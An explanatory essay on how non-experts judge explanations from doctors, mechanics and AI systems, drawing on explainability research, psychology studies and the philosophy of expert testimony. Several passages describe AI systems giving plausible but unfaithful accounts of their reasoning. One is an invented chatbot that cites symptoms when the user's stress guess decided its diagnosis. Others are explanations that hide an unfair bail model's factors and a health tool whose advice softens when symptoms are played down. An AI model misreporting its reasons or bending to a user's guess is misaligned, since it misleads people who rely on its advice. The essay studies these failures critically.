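# Persuasive and Accurate Explanations: How Non-Experts Judge Doctors, Mechanics and AI Systems

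## Four questions to ask of an explanation

An explanation here is a person's or machine's answer to the question "why did you conclude that?" Doctors give explanations with a diagnosis, mechanics give them with an estimate, and chatbots now give them with advice about health, money and law. Most people who receive these explanations are laypeople who lack the knowledge to check the conclusion directly, so they often have to judge it mostly by the explanation. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, have developed terms for the ways an explanation can be good or bad, and many of these terms apply equally well to explanations from doctors and mechanics.

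*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begins with a story about an author's father, who had cancer. His oncologist described the state of the disease, went through the treatment options, answered his questions and explained the patient's own role. The father felt like a partner with some control. He trusted the treatment because he could understand the explanation, and the doctor's bedside manner won him over.

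There is no reason to doubt this oncologist. Still, very little in the story bears on whether the treatment was the right one, or on whether the reasons the father heard were the ones that had settled the choice. A hospital protocol or plain habit could have settled it, and the conversation might have gone exactly the same way. The father's trust runs together four separate questions:

- **Is the explanation understandable?** Can this listener follow it?
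- **Is it convincing?** Does it move the listener to accept the conclusion?
- **Is it faithful?** Does it report accurately what produced the conclusion?
- **Is the conclusion correct?** Is the diagnosis true, or the decision right, whatever explanation comes with it?

### NIST's four principles

The NIST report sets out four principles for AI systems that have to explain themselves:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output, or for the process behind it.
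- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand them.
- *Explanation Accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- *Knowledge Limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough.

The Explanation principle is deliberately weak, since any reasons satisfy it, even false or unintelligible ones. A system that also meets the Meaningful principle gives reasons people can follow, but those reasons may still misdescribe the system. Only the Explanation Accuracy principle requires them to be correct. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from "decision accuracy", which is whether the system's judgement was right. A system's explanation of how it reached an answer can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the answer is right.

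Under Knowledge Limits, a system should decline to answer when it can't answer reliably. The report's example is a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should respond that it found no bird. If the picture shows a blurry bird, it should respond that the image is too poor to identify the species. This prevents some wrong answers, but the answers the program does give may still be wrong.

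None of the four principles covers persuasion. Leaving it out makes sense in guidance for people who build systems, but the father's story is as much about persuasion as understanding. An explanation can be easy to understand and still fail to persuade. People who have sat through false alarms may ignore "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", a very clear US National Weather Service alert that the report uses as an example. Non-experts can also be persuaded by an explanation they don't understand well enough to judge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may find a diagnosis convincing when the explanation uses technical terms, even though a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning.

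An explanation can be simplified and still be faithful. Phillips and colleagues describe a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate, and differently again to friends and parents. The outline omits detail but is still true, and a layperson could hardly use the full version. Simplification becomes a problem when it leaves out the detail that decided the outcome.

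### Plausibility and faithfulness

Computer scientists use *plausibility* for how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* for how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model, the trained program that produces the output (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). In everyday use, "plausible" suggests that something is likely to be true, but in this technical sense an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*).

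Plausibility therefore depends on the audience, as the patient and the doctor above show, while faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the process it describes.

The 2020 paper illustrates the separation with a system in which one part makes a decision and another generates a text to go with it. The builders trained the second part on explanations written by people, so its text will tend to resemble a good human explanation, but nothing ties that text to how the first part reached the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg then imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An unconvincing one would at least give the judge a reason to look further.

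Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Researchers can test faithfulness by running experiments on the model itself, though *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Explanations simplify, so no one should expect them to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

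### An invented headache

In an invented case, a user writes to a chatbot: "I've had a dull headache since yesterday. No fever, and my vision is fine. It's probably stress." The chatbot replies that the cause is tension, and cites the lack of fever and vision changes.

Suppose the reply would have been the same if the user had not mentioned the fever or the vision. Without the user's last sentence, however, it would have named no cause and recommended seeing a doctor. Then the user's guess produced the diagnosis, and the two signs cited in the explanation did not affect it.

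Most users would find this reply convincing because it resembles what a doctor might tell them. The example is designed so that the reply is unfaithful. Whether it is correct depends on what is causing the headache. The table varies the stated reason and the true cause, but in every row the remark about stress produced the answer.

| The reply: "It's tension, because…" | True cause | Convincing | Faithful | Correct |
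|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you have no fever and your vision is normal" | painkillers taken too often | yes | no | no |
| "you told me it was probably stress" | painkillers taken too often | no | yes | no |
| "headaches that start on a Tuesday usually are" | tension | no | no | yes |
| "you have no fever and your vision is normal" | tension | yes | no | yes |

The reply that cites the user's own remark is unimpressive, but it is the most useful of the four to a careful user because it shows that the chatbot has added nothing to the user's guess. The problem in the bottom row is the hardest to notice because the headache passes and the user trusts the chatbot more. The next time the chatbot says "it's probably stress", the user may have something worse.

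Remarks of this kind can change a real system's advice. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool launched in January 2026, and published the results that February, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In borderline cases where family or friends played down the symptoms, the tool's advice shifted toward less urgent care. The Indian news outlet NDTV gave the odds ratio as 11.7 (1 means no effect), with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. The interval is wide, and the researchers used synthetic cases at a single point in time. The figure also covers only the tool's advice, not the reasons it gave, so it supports only the part of the invented case about what changes the answer.

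Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the other half with an invented system that classifies film reviews. It first selects the words that matter, then classifies the review from those words alone. It wrongly classifies this review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The word "Iran" decided the verdict, and replacing it with "Hawaii" flips the result, but the system displays "disappointed" as the reason. Training the selecting part to imitate the words people pick when they justify a verdict was enough to cause this mismatch, because people avoid giving a country as their reason.

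### Reasons as argument, reasons as report

The chatbot's reply, "No fever, normal vision", can be read as an *argument* that these facts support the conclusion that the cause is tension, or as a *report* that these facts produced that conclusion. People use "because" for both and seldom say which they mean. The reply is false as a report but passable as an argument, since a normal temperature and normal vision count a little against an infection and against some kinds of migraine.

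Checking a chatbot's argument for a headache diagnosis requires only knowledge of headaches. A mathematical proof is the clearest example of such an argument, because it is valid or invalid regardless of how the mathematician found it. If the chatbot instead reports how it reached the diagnosis, checking that report requires only knowledge of the chatbot. A layperson usually has neither kind of knowledge, but a true report can still help them in a way that an argument cannot. For example, if the chatbot reports that it relied on the user's own guess, the user can see without medical training that the diagnosis is worth no more than that guess.

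Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar distinction for systems that highlight words in a text. The highlighted words may be a *summary*, which the system selects first and then uses to make its decision, or *evidence*, which it selects afterwards to support a decision it has already made. Jacovi and Goldberg favour systems that openly offer evidence. Such a system bases its decision on the full text, selects some words, and then verifies that those words alone lead it to the same decision. This check guarantees that the words support the decision for this system, but not that they are everything the system relied on, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

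Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people should treat a language model's explanations of its own answers as arguments to evaluate critically, not as faithful accounts of how it reached those answers. In their medical example, the model presents the clinical evidence for and against several candidate diagnoses, and the doctor decides. This seems right for the doctor. But the researchers also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal, because a doctor who has weighed the evidence can act on it regardless of what produced it. The warning applies much better to a patient at home who cannot weigh the evidence. That patient has to take the argument on trust, and so relies on the process that produced it.

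### Where an AI system's stated reasons come from

Some AI systems need no separate explanation. A small decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions ending in a verdict, and a person can read it from top to bottom. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable. When nobody can read a system this way, engineers often use a separate tool that varies the input, records how the output changes, and estimates which parts of the input mattered. The language models behind chatbots can also generate an explanation the same way they generate everything else.

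A language model produces text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. To produce each piece, it runs a very large numerical calculation over all the text so far, both the user's message and what the model has already generated. The answer is the resulting text, and no part of it is a record of these calculations.

**The chain of thought.** Many current models generate working before the answer. Armin Ronacher, a programmer, stressed in August 2026 that this working is ordinary text, which the model puts into a scratchpad. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, lists typical contents: restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. The model then calculates its answer from text that includes this working, so the working can shape the answer. This makes the working more likely to be a report than anything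 the model generates later. It may still not be one, because the calculation can also draw on something missing from the working, such as a user's remark about stress.

**Is the reasoning shown in full or summarised?** Users often see only a summary of an AI system's reasoning. Anthropic says that its developer interface returns a summary of the model's thinking, written by a different model, and that no setting returns the original. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* likewise describes showing users only a summary. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral exposed the raw text as of March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). A summary can leave out an important sentence from the original reasoning.

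A **post-hoc explanation** starts from a finished answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses different prompts for summaries and post-hoc explanations. The summary prompt gives a model the working and asks it to condense the key events and outcomes. The post-hoc prompt leaves out the working, gives the model a question and a predicted answer, and asks why that answer is correct. The same instruction could be used with a wrong answer. Another prompt asks the model to argue both sides, giving reasons why an answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

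Asking a chatbot "why did you say that?" is close to the post-hoc case. The model generates its reply from the conversation so far, which contains its earlier answer but not always the reasoning it generated before answering. For the older models o3 and o4-mini, the OpenAI guide describes discarding this reasoning after each turn. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how that process ran.

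Such explanations still tend to be plausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this to how models are trained. A model learns the form of a reasoned explanation from a broad range of human writing, and is then trained further on human feedback. The people giving that feedback see the text but not the model's calculation, so they can reward an explanation for reading well but cannot directly reward it for being faithful.

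Even so, these explanations carry some true information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had AI models predict how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanations of its own answers. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But this result covers many cases, and a reader can't use it to tell whether the explanation in a single reply is faithful.

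## What convinces people who cannot check an explanation

A user who accepts "no fever, normal vision" as grounds for diagnosing a tension headache is accepting the explanation without checking the medicine. Psychologists have spent nearly fifty years studying what makes such explanations acceptable. They usually add logically irrelevant material to a request or explanation and test whether people accept it more readily. Some of the best-known effects are small or occur only under narrow conditions.

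### Any reason at all

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people respond to the content of a reason or just to being given one. In a university library in New York, an experimenter asked to go ahead of 120 people who were about to put money in the copying machine, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard only the request, some also heard "because I'm in a rush", and others heard "because I have to make copies". Langer and colleagues called this last reason "placebic" because it adds nothing to a request to use a copier. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

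| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. If people had attended to the content, it should have worked no better than no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which they agree to a favour if the request comes with any reason. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect, which they took to mean that people start listening once agreeing would inconvenience them.

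These percentages rest on very few people. For a small favour, 14 of 15 people complied when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 when given no reason, so the famous effect is a difference of five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated this gap as 33 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error) of 14. Across small and large favours together, 37.5% of people complied when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The empty reason's advantage over no reason was then 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11.

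A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), went against the script theory. People at copiers complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". Both requests gave a reason, so people must have been listening to what the reason was. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a much weaker claim than the one in popular retellings, which suggest that saying "because" is enough to make people comply.

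Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and at lunch the app recommended salad. The first group saw no explanations. The second saw empty ones, such as a request to enter age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third saw fuller explanations that mentioned calorie needs and the system's certainty. Two people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the second and all ten in the third. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

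Groups of ten can only suggest an effect, and all the participants had a background in IT. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One told users that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The "because" clause adds nothing, but the promise of a best result does, and all four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother. *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, reports evidence of the opposite effect from a different task, in which people used an AI's prediction to help them judge whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser. People who saw bogus explanations followed the AI less often than people who saw none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

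An empty reason probably works sometimes, when agreeing seems to be little trouble. This matters for advice because people often can't see what they risk by accepting it. Letting someone copy twenty pages ahead of you is an obvious nuisance, but accepting that a headache is only tension does no noticeable harm until later.

### Irrelevant technical detail

There is much better evidence that technical language convinces people. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which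 only restates the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and frontal-lobe circuitry, which added nothing to the logic.

The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding statements about the brain to bad explanations raised their ratings among novices and students but not among experts. Experts rated good explanations lower when they included such statements.

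This result has held up fairly well. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test on bad explanations five times. Across these repeats and the original data, neuroscience language raised ratings by an estimated 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) includes an online study of 430 people, in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. In the classroom experiment, however, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's.

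Adding a picture of a brain to an article seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. In 2008 McCabe and Castel reported that people agreed more with a news article about brain scans as lie detectors when a brain image appeared beside it. Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with the same article and 1,971 people. When they pooled their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original study. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2013), also found little evidence that brain images are especially persuasive. They noted that people may reasonably find an image persuasive if it conveys relevant information.

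In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) pooled 60 experiments on neuroscience text and images, with 13,088 participants. The average effect was a modest one, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find no effect or a slightly negative one. There were also signs of publication bias, so journals may have published positive results more readily than null ones. The effect was stronger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was, or how well people felt they understood, than when they asked how convincing it was or collected mock jury verdicts. Technical detail seems to give people a sense of understanding more reliably than it changes their minds.

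Neuroscience may be only one example of a more general effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that people were more satisfied with longer explanations, though length does not account for the whole effect of adding neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* adds that people prefer explanations that include a vacuous label for the thing explained. For example, telling a patient that his lower back hurts because he has lumbago does not explain the pain, because "lumbago" just means pain in the lower back.

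### One cause instead of two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, studied a preference for simpler explanations, which is harder to call a mistake. She asked students to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases each cause one of them. The students were not told how common the diseases were, and had to choose the most satisfying explanation. Of the students given this choice, 96% picked the single disease.

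Among those who chose the single disease, 17% mentioned simplicity, 39% said that one disease was enough to account for both symptoms, and 39% said that one disease was more likely than two. The last reason holds when the diseases are equally common. If each disease affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, and having one makes no difference to the chance of having another, then 50 aliens have the disease that causes both symptoms, while only about three have both of the others. But if only one alien has the single disease, the two-disease explanation becomes about three times as likely as the simple one.

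In later experiments, Lombrozo told people how common each disease was and tested whether they would still prefer a simpler explanation that was less likely. People needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favoured two diseases over one. Those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was, so a bad diagnosis could distort their beliefs about the next patient. People stopped preferring the simpler explanation when the figures left no doubt that the complex one was more probable.

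People do not always prefer simpler explanations. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference for simplicity was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as in the alien example. It was modest when there was only one effect to explain, and it reversed under another arrangement of causes. A preference for longer explanations can also conflict with a preference for fewer causes, although a speaker can satisfy both by describing one cause at length.

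### Familiar, easy and confident

People also judge an explanation by comparing it with what they already believe. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of how researchers evaluate explainable AI (XAI), treats this comparison as the core of plausibility. It describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which 47 law students saw explanations of an unfair model for bail decisions. The explanations hid the unfair factors, matched what people expect of a fair decision, and raised the students' trust in the model.

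Using background knowledge this way is reasonable. Someone who knows a little about headaches should doubt an explanation that blames the day of the week. But this check fails when the listener's belief has shaped the explanation. In the invented headache case, the reply fits what the user thinks because the user supplied the diagnosis, so the fit is not evidence that the user's guess was right.

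Ease of processing, or fluency, has a similar effect. People tend to treat information that comes to mind easily as familiar and true, as Michael and colleagues note in discussing earlier research. They suggest that this may be why the brain picture did so little. A diagram of a bicycle pump helps a novice follow how the pump works, but a scan of the frontal lobes may be no more help than an ink blot. The appeal of technical language can still fit this account, because the neuroscience in Weisberg's materials was a short sentence that anyone could read easily. Obscure jargon probably lacks that appeal, and Väth and colleagues cite evidence that plain language works better than pompous language in science communication.

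The effect of confidence is harder to assess because confident speakers often differ from hesitant ones in other ways too. Eiband and colleagues' diet app study offers limited evidence. The fuller explanations displayed high system certainty, and the four people in that group who chose the salad gave this as their reason. The certainty was fictional, since the researchers had simulated the recommendations without a working algorithm. Five others in the group noticed the high certainty but sensibly rejected the salad anyway, because its gain over the other meals seemed too small to override the mother's taste.

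### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of their own understanding, so listeners cannot reliably guard against these problems by accepting only explanations they think they understand.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) showed this with ordinary objects, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They taught participants a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a full, step-by-step causal account. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

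People rated their understanding of mechanisms such as zippers lower after trying to explain them. Most people have used a zipper thousands of times, but few can say how the slider makes the teeth lock. Rozenblit and Keil called people's tendency to overestimate their understanding the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The drop in ratings was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully account for it. In a later review, Keil (2003) described participants as greatly surprised by their own ignorance.

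One likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English encourages this mistake. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio carries sound.

The original experiment concerned knowledge people already had, but hearing an explanation may make the problem worse. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them, because they assume that if they can follow an explanation at one level, they also understand the deeper mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that trust in an authority could lead people to mistake a shallow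 explanation for a deep one.

The philosopher J. D. Trout concluded more broadly that people's sense of understanding an explanation is often independent of its accuracy, according to the summary of his work in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. In the experiments above, for example, a restated finding feels more like an explanation when it mentions the frontal lobes, even though the listener learns nothing more about why the finding occurred. The sense of understanding can also be genuine and still mislead, because a person can fully understand a false explanation, such as the theory that the sun circles the earth.

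Trying to explain something is a better test of understanding than introspection. A patient who tries to retell the doctor's account step by step will often find a step they can't explain. But retelling can't show that a complete and coherent account is false.

### Why good explanations are often true

People have reason to consider how good an explanation seems. Scientists and detectives regularly use what philosophers call *inference to the best explanation*, which means choosing, from several possible explanations, the one that would best account for the evidence if it were true. This method would rarely work if the features that make an explanation appealing had nothing to do with truth.

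Simplicity has the clearest connection to accuracy. Each additional cause is usually one more thing that has to be true, which is why one disease was more probable than two in the alien example, where all the diseases were equally common. Lombrozo adds a statistical argument that a complicated hypothesis has more room to fit accidents in the data, so it may match the cases already seen very closely and then predict new cases poorly. But Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) observe in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* that a simple explanation generally starts out more probable but often accounts for the data less well, so a sensible judge has to weigh both.

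Coherence and detail can be signs that an explanation is true. Inventing a consistent account is harder than reporting what really happened, and detail gives listeners more to check. If a mechanic names the worn part and its position, a second mechanic can easily refute the claim if it is wrong. Coherence and detail stop being useful signs when they take no effort to invent and nobody checks them.

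An online study by Väth and colleagues also provides direct evidence that laypeople can tell better explanations from worse ones. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations above bad ones, by 0.89 to 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, a gap Väth and colleagues found surprisingly small. The bad explanations were circular rather than false, so the result shows only that people noticed, at least some of the time, when an explanation explained nothing. The experiment didn't test whether they could spot a well-built explanation that was wrong, which is harder and matters more for a patient.

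Inference to the best explanation has another weakness when laypeople use it, because it depends on comparing rival explanations. A patient or a chatbot user usually hears only one, from a speaker who has already chosen it. That explanation is then "best" only because the listener has thought of no alternative. According to Neuroscience News, Vrantsidis, whose research with Lombrozo bears on this problem, advises people to consider causes that are absent or that nobody has mentioned, but a person without medical training may not be able to name any.

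### When persuasiveness is evidence

So a convincing explanation is sometimes good evidence that the conclusion is right and sometimes almost none. What separates these cases is how often the same speaker would have sounded equally convincing when wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

> odds after hearing the explanation = odds before × P(convincing | right) ÷ P(convincing | wrong)

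P(convincing | right) is the probability that the listener finds the explanation convincing if the answer is right, and P(convincing | wrong) is the same probability if the answer is wrong. The *likelihood ratio* is the first divided by the second. If the ratio is 1, a convincing explanation doesn't change the odds that the answer is right.

If an adviser's answers are right 70% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Suppose the explanations for right answers convince the listener 90% of the time. If explanations for wrong answers convince the listener 80% of the time, being convinced multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. This raises them to about 2.63, and the probability that the answer is right from 70% to about 72%. If explanations for wrong answers convince the listener only 30% of the time, the odds triple to 7, and the probability rises to 87.5%.

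The same sums are easier to follow as counts. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong:

| How often wrong answers convince | Right and convincing | Wrong and convincing | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right if convincing | Chance of being right if unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 630 | 90 | 3 | 87.5% | 25% |
| 80% | 630 | 240 | 1.125 | 72% | 54% |
| 90% | 630 | 270 | 1 | 70% | 70% |

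A convincing explanation feels equally convincing to the listener in every row, whether it should move them by seventeen points or not at all. With the adviser in the middle row, a convincing explanation should add about two points, while an unconvincing one should take away sixteen (last column). A listener with such an adviser should therefore pay more attention to the rare unconvincing explanation than to the many convincing ones.

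The ratio falls towards 1 when a speaker can argue equally well for right and wrong answers. A skilled debater can do this, and so can a language model prompted to explain why a given answer is correct. The adviser in the bottom row is still right 70% of the time, so someone with no better source may do well to follow the advice. But their confidence in the advice has to come from the adviser's record, because the explanation gives them no further reason to believe it.

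Making explanations more persuasive can therefore make them less informative. Suppose right answers convince users 90% of the time and wrong ones 30%, and a designer then improves the presentation of every answer, raising the figures to 99% and 90%. Users will be happier with the explanations, but the likelihood ratio will have dropped from 3 to 1.1. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* raises this objection to selecting explanation methods for plausibility, arguing that the procedure does not tie plausible explanations to correct answers and so leads to more wrong answers with plausible explanations. The practice is common. Of 181 papers that proposed a new explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility as a measure.

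The ratio is specific to each speaker and listener. The experts in Weisberg's study were not misled by the neuroscience language that impressed novices, so the same explanations would be better evidence for experts than for novices. The formula covers correctness but not faithfulness.

It is hard for listeners to know how often a speaker convinces them when wrong, because they can only count the errors that come to light. A driver whose car breaks down again the next day discovers that the mechanic was wrong. But if a doctor misdiagnoses a headache that then fades by itself, the patient doesn't discover the error and will remember the diagnosis as one more convincing explanation that turned out to be right.

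## When a layperson has good reason to believe an expert

A listener who does not know how often an adviser sounds convincing when wrong can still look for evidence about the adviser, such as her training, her past results, or whether other experts agree with her. Philosophers have long asked how much a non-expert can learn from such evidence. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Later philosophers have asked whether a layperson can have good reason to believe something when only an expert understands the grounds for it, and whom a layperson should believe when two experts disagree.

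### Believing without having the reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction (an early extra beat). He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and some takes years of training to understand.

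Hardwig argues that these beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if he has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. The car's owner can rely on the mechanic to know what is wrong with the carburettor if he has grounds for thinking that the mechanic has done the work that would reveal it. This holds even if the owner could never do that work himself or follow the mechanic's reasons. Otherwise, Hardwig says, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society learned more.

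Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes an article on particle physics with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Collecting the data alone took about fifty person-years, so no one person could have done the experiment.

Hardwig also makes a more doubtful claim, that the layperson's reason for trusting the expert is not evidence for what the expert says. He argues that the case for a carburettor fault is no stronger after the owner learns that the mechanic has evidence of one. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this. If a competent mechanic blames the carburettor more often when it is faulty than when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is above one and his diagnosis raises the odds of a fault. But Hardwig is right that the owner's evidence depends on the mechanic's, so the diagnosis gives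 the owner no evidence if the mechanic never looked under the bonnet.

Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to the expert. A patient can object to a diagnosis, but only someone with medical training can judge whether the objection is sound, so the patient may have to give it up even if it still seems sound to him. Hardwig allows exceptions when the layperson can show that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These problems matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments themselves.

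*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and then believing them on their authority. The tension eases once we separate evidence about the expert from evidence about the subject. A driver can defer to a mechanic about carburettors and still judge for himself whether the mechanic is honest. Hardwig seems to ask for too much deference when a layperson has relevant facts that the expert lacks. A patient who remembers that a drug made her ill last year should tell her doctor, and should doubt the prescription if the doctor ignores this.

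Hardwig gives much less guidance for cases where experts disagree. Unless the layperson can rank the experts, he must suspend belief or choose on a basis that Hardwig admits is not rational. Hardwig calls the practical problem of identifying the best experts "often excruciating", and gives the example of a patient with conflicting medical opinions. Hardwig insists only that the patient should not read up on the illness and make his own diagnosis.

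### Goldman's question

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether novices can justifiably trust one expert more than another when the two disagree. He sets aside training in the field, since most people lack the time or ability to do it before they have to decide. Novices also can't judge experts the way scientists judge each other, by comparing an expert's claims with their own opinions on the subject, because they have no such opinions, or none they trust enough.

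Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people who claim specialist knowledge. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to use them to answer new questions, whether or not others regard that person as an expert. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

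### The experts' arguments

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether it is true. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. Suppose a mechanic says that a car's brake pads are three millimetres thick and that this is too thin. The driver can measure the pads, but he can't tell how thick they ought to be. An expert's argument usually rests on many esoteric statements, and the novice will also have trouble judging how strongly they support the conclusion.

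A novice can rarely get what Goldman calls *direct argumentative justification*, which means being justified in believing a conclusion because one is justified in believing the premises and that they support it. He may still get *indirect argumentative justification* by inferring from the way an expert argues that she knows more than her rival and is therefore more likely to be right. For example, one expert may answer every piece of evidence her rival offers, while the rival never answers hers. The novice cannot tell whether her answers are good, but he can see that only she gives them. Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise.

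Goldman is more cautious about quick, smooth replies. They may be a sign that an expert has already thought an objection through, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound just as fluent without knowing as much. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for a good demeanour, as in trials.

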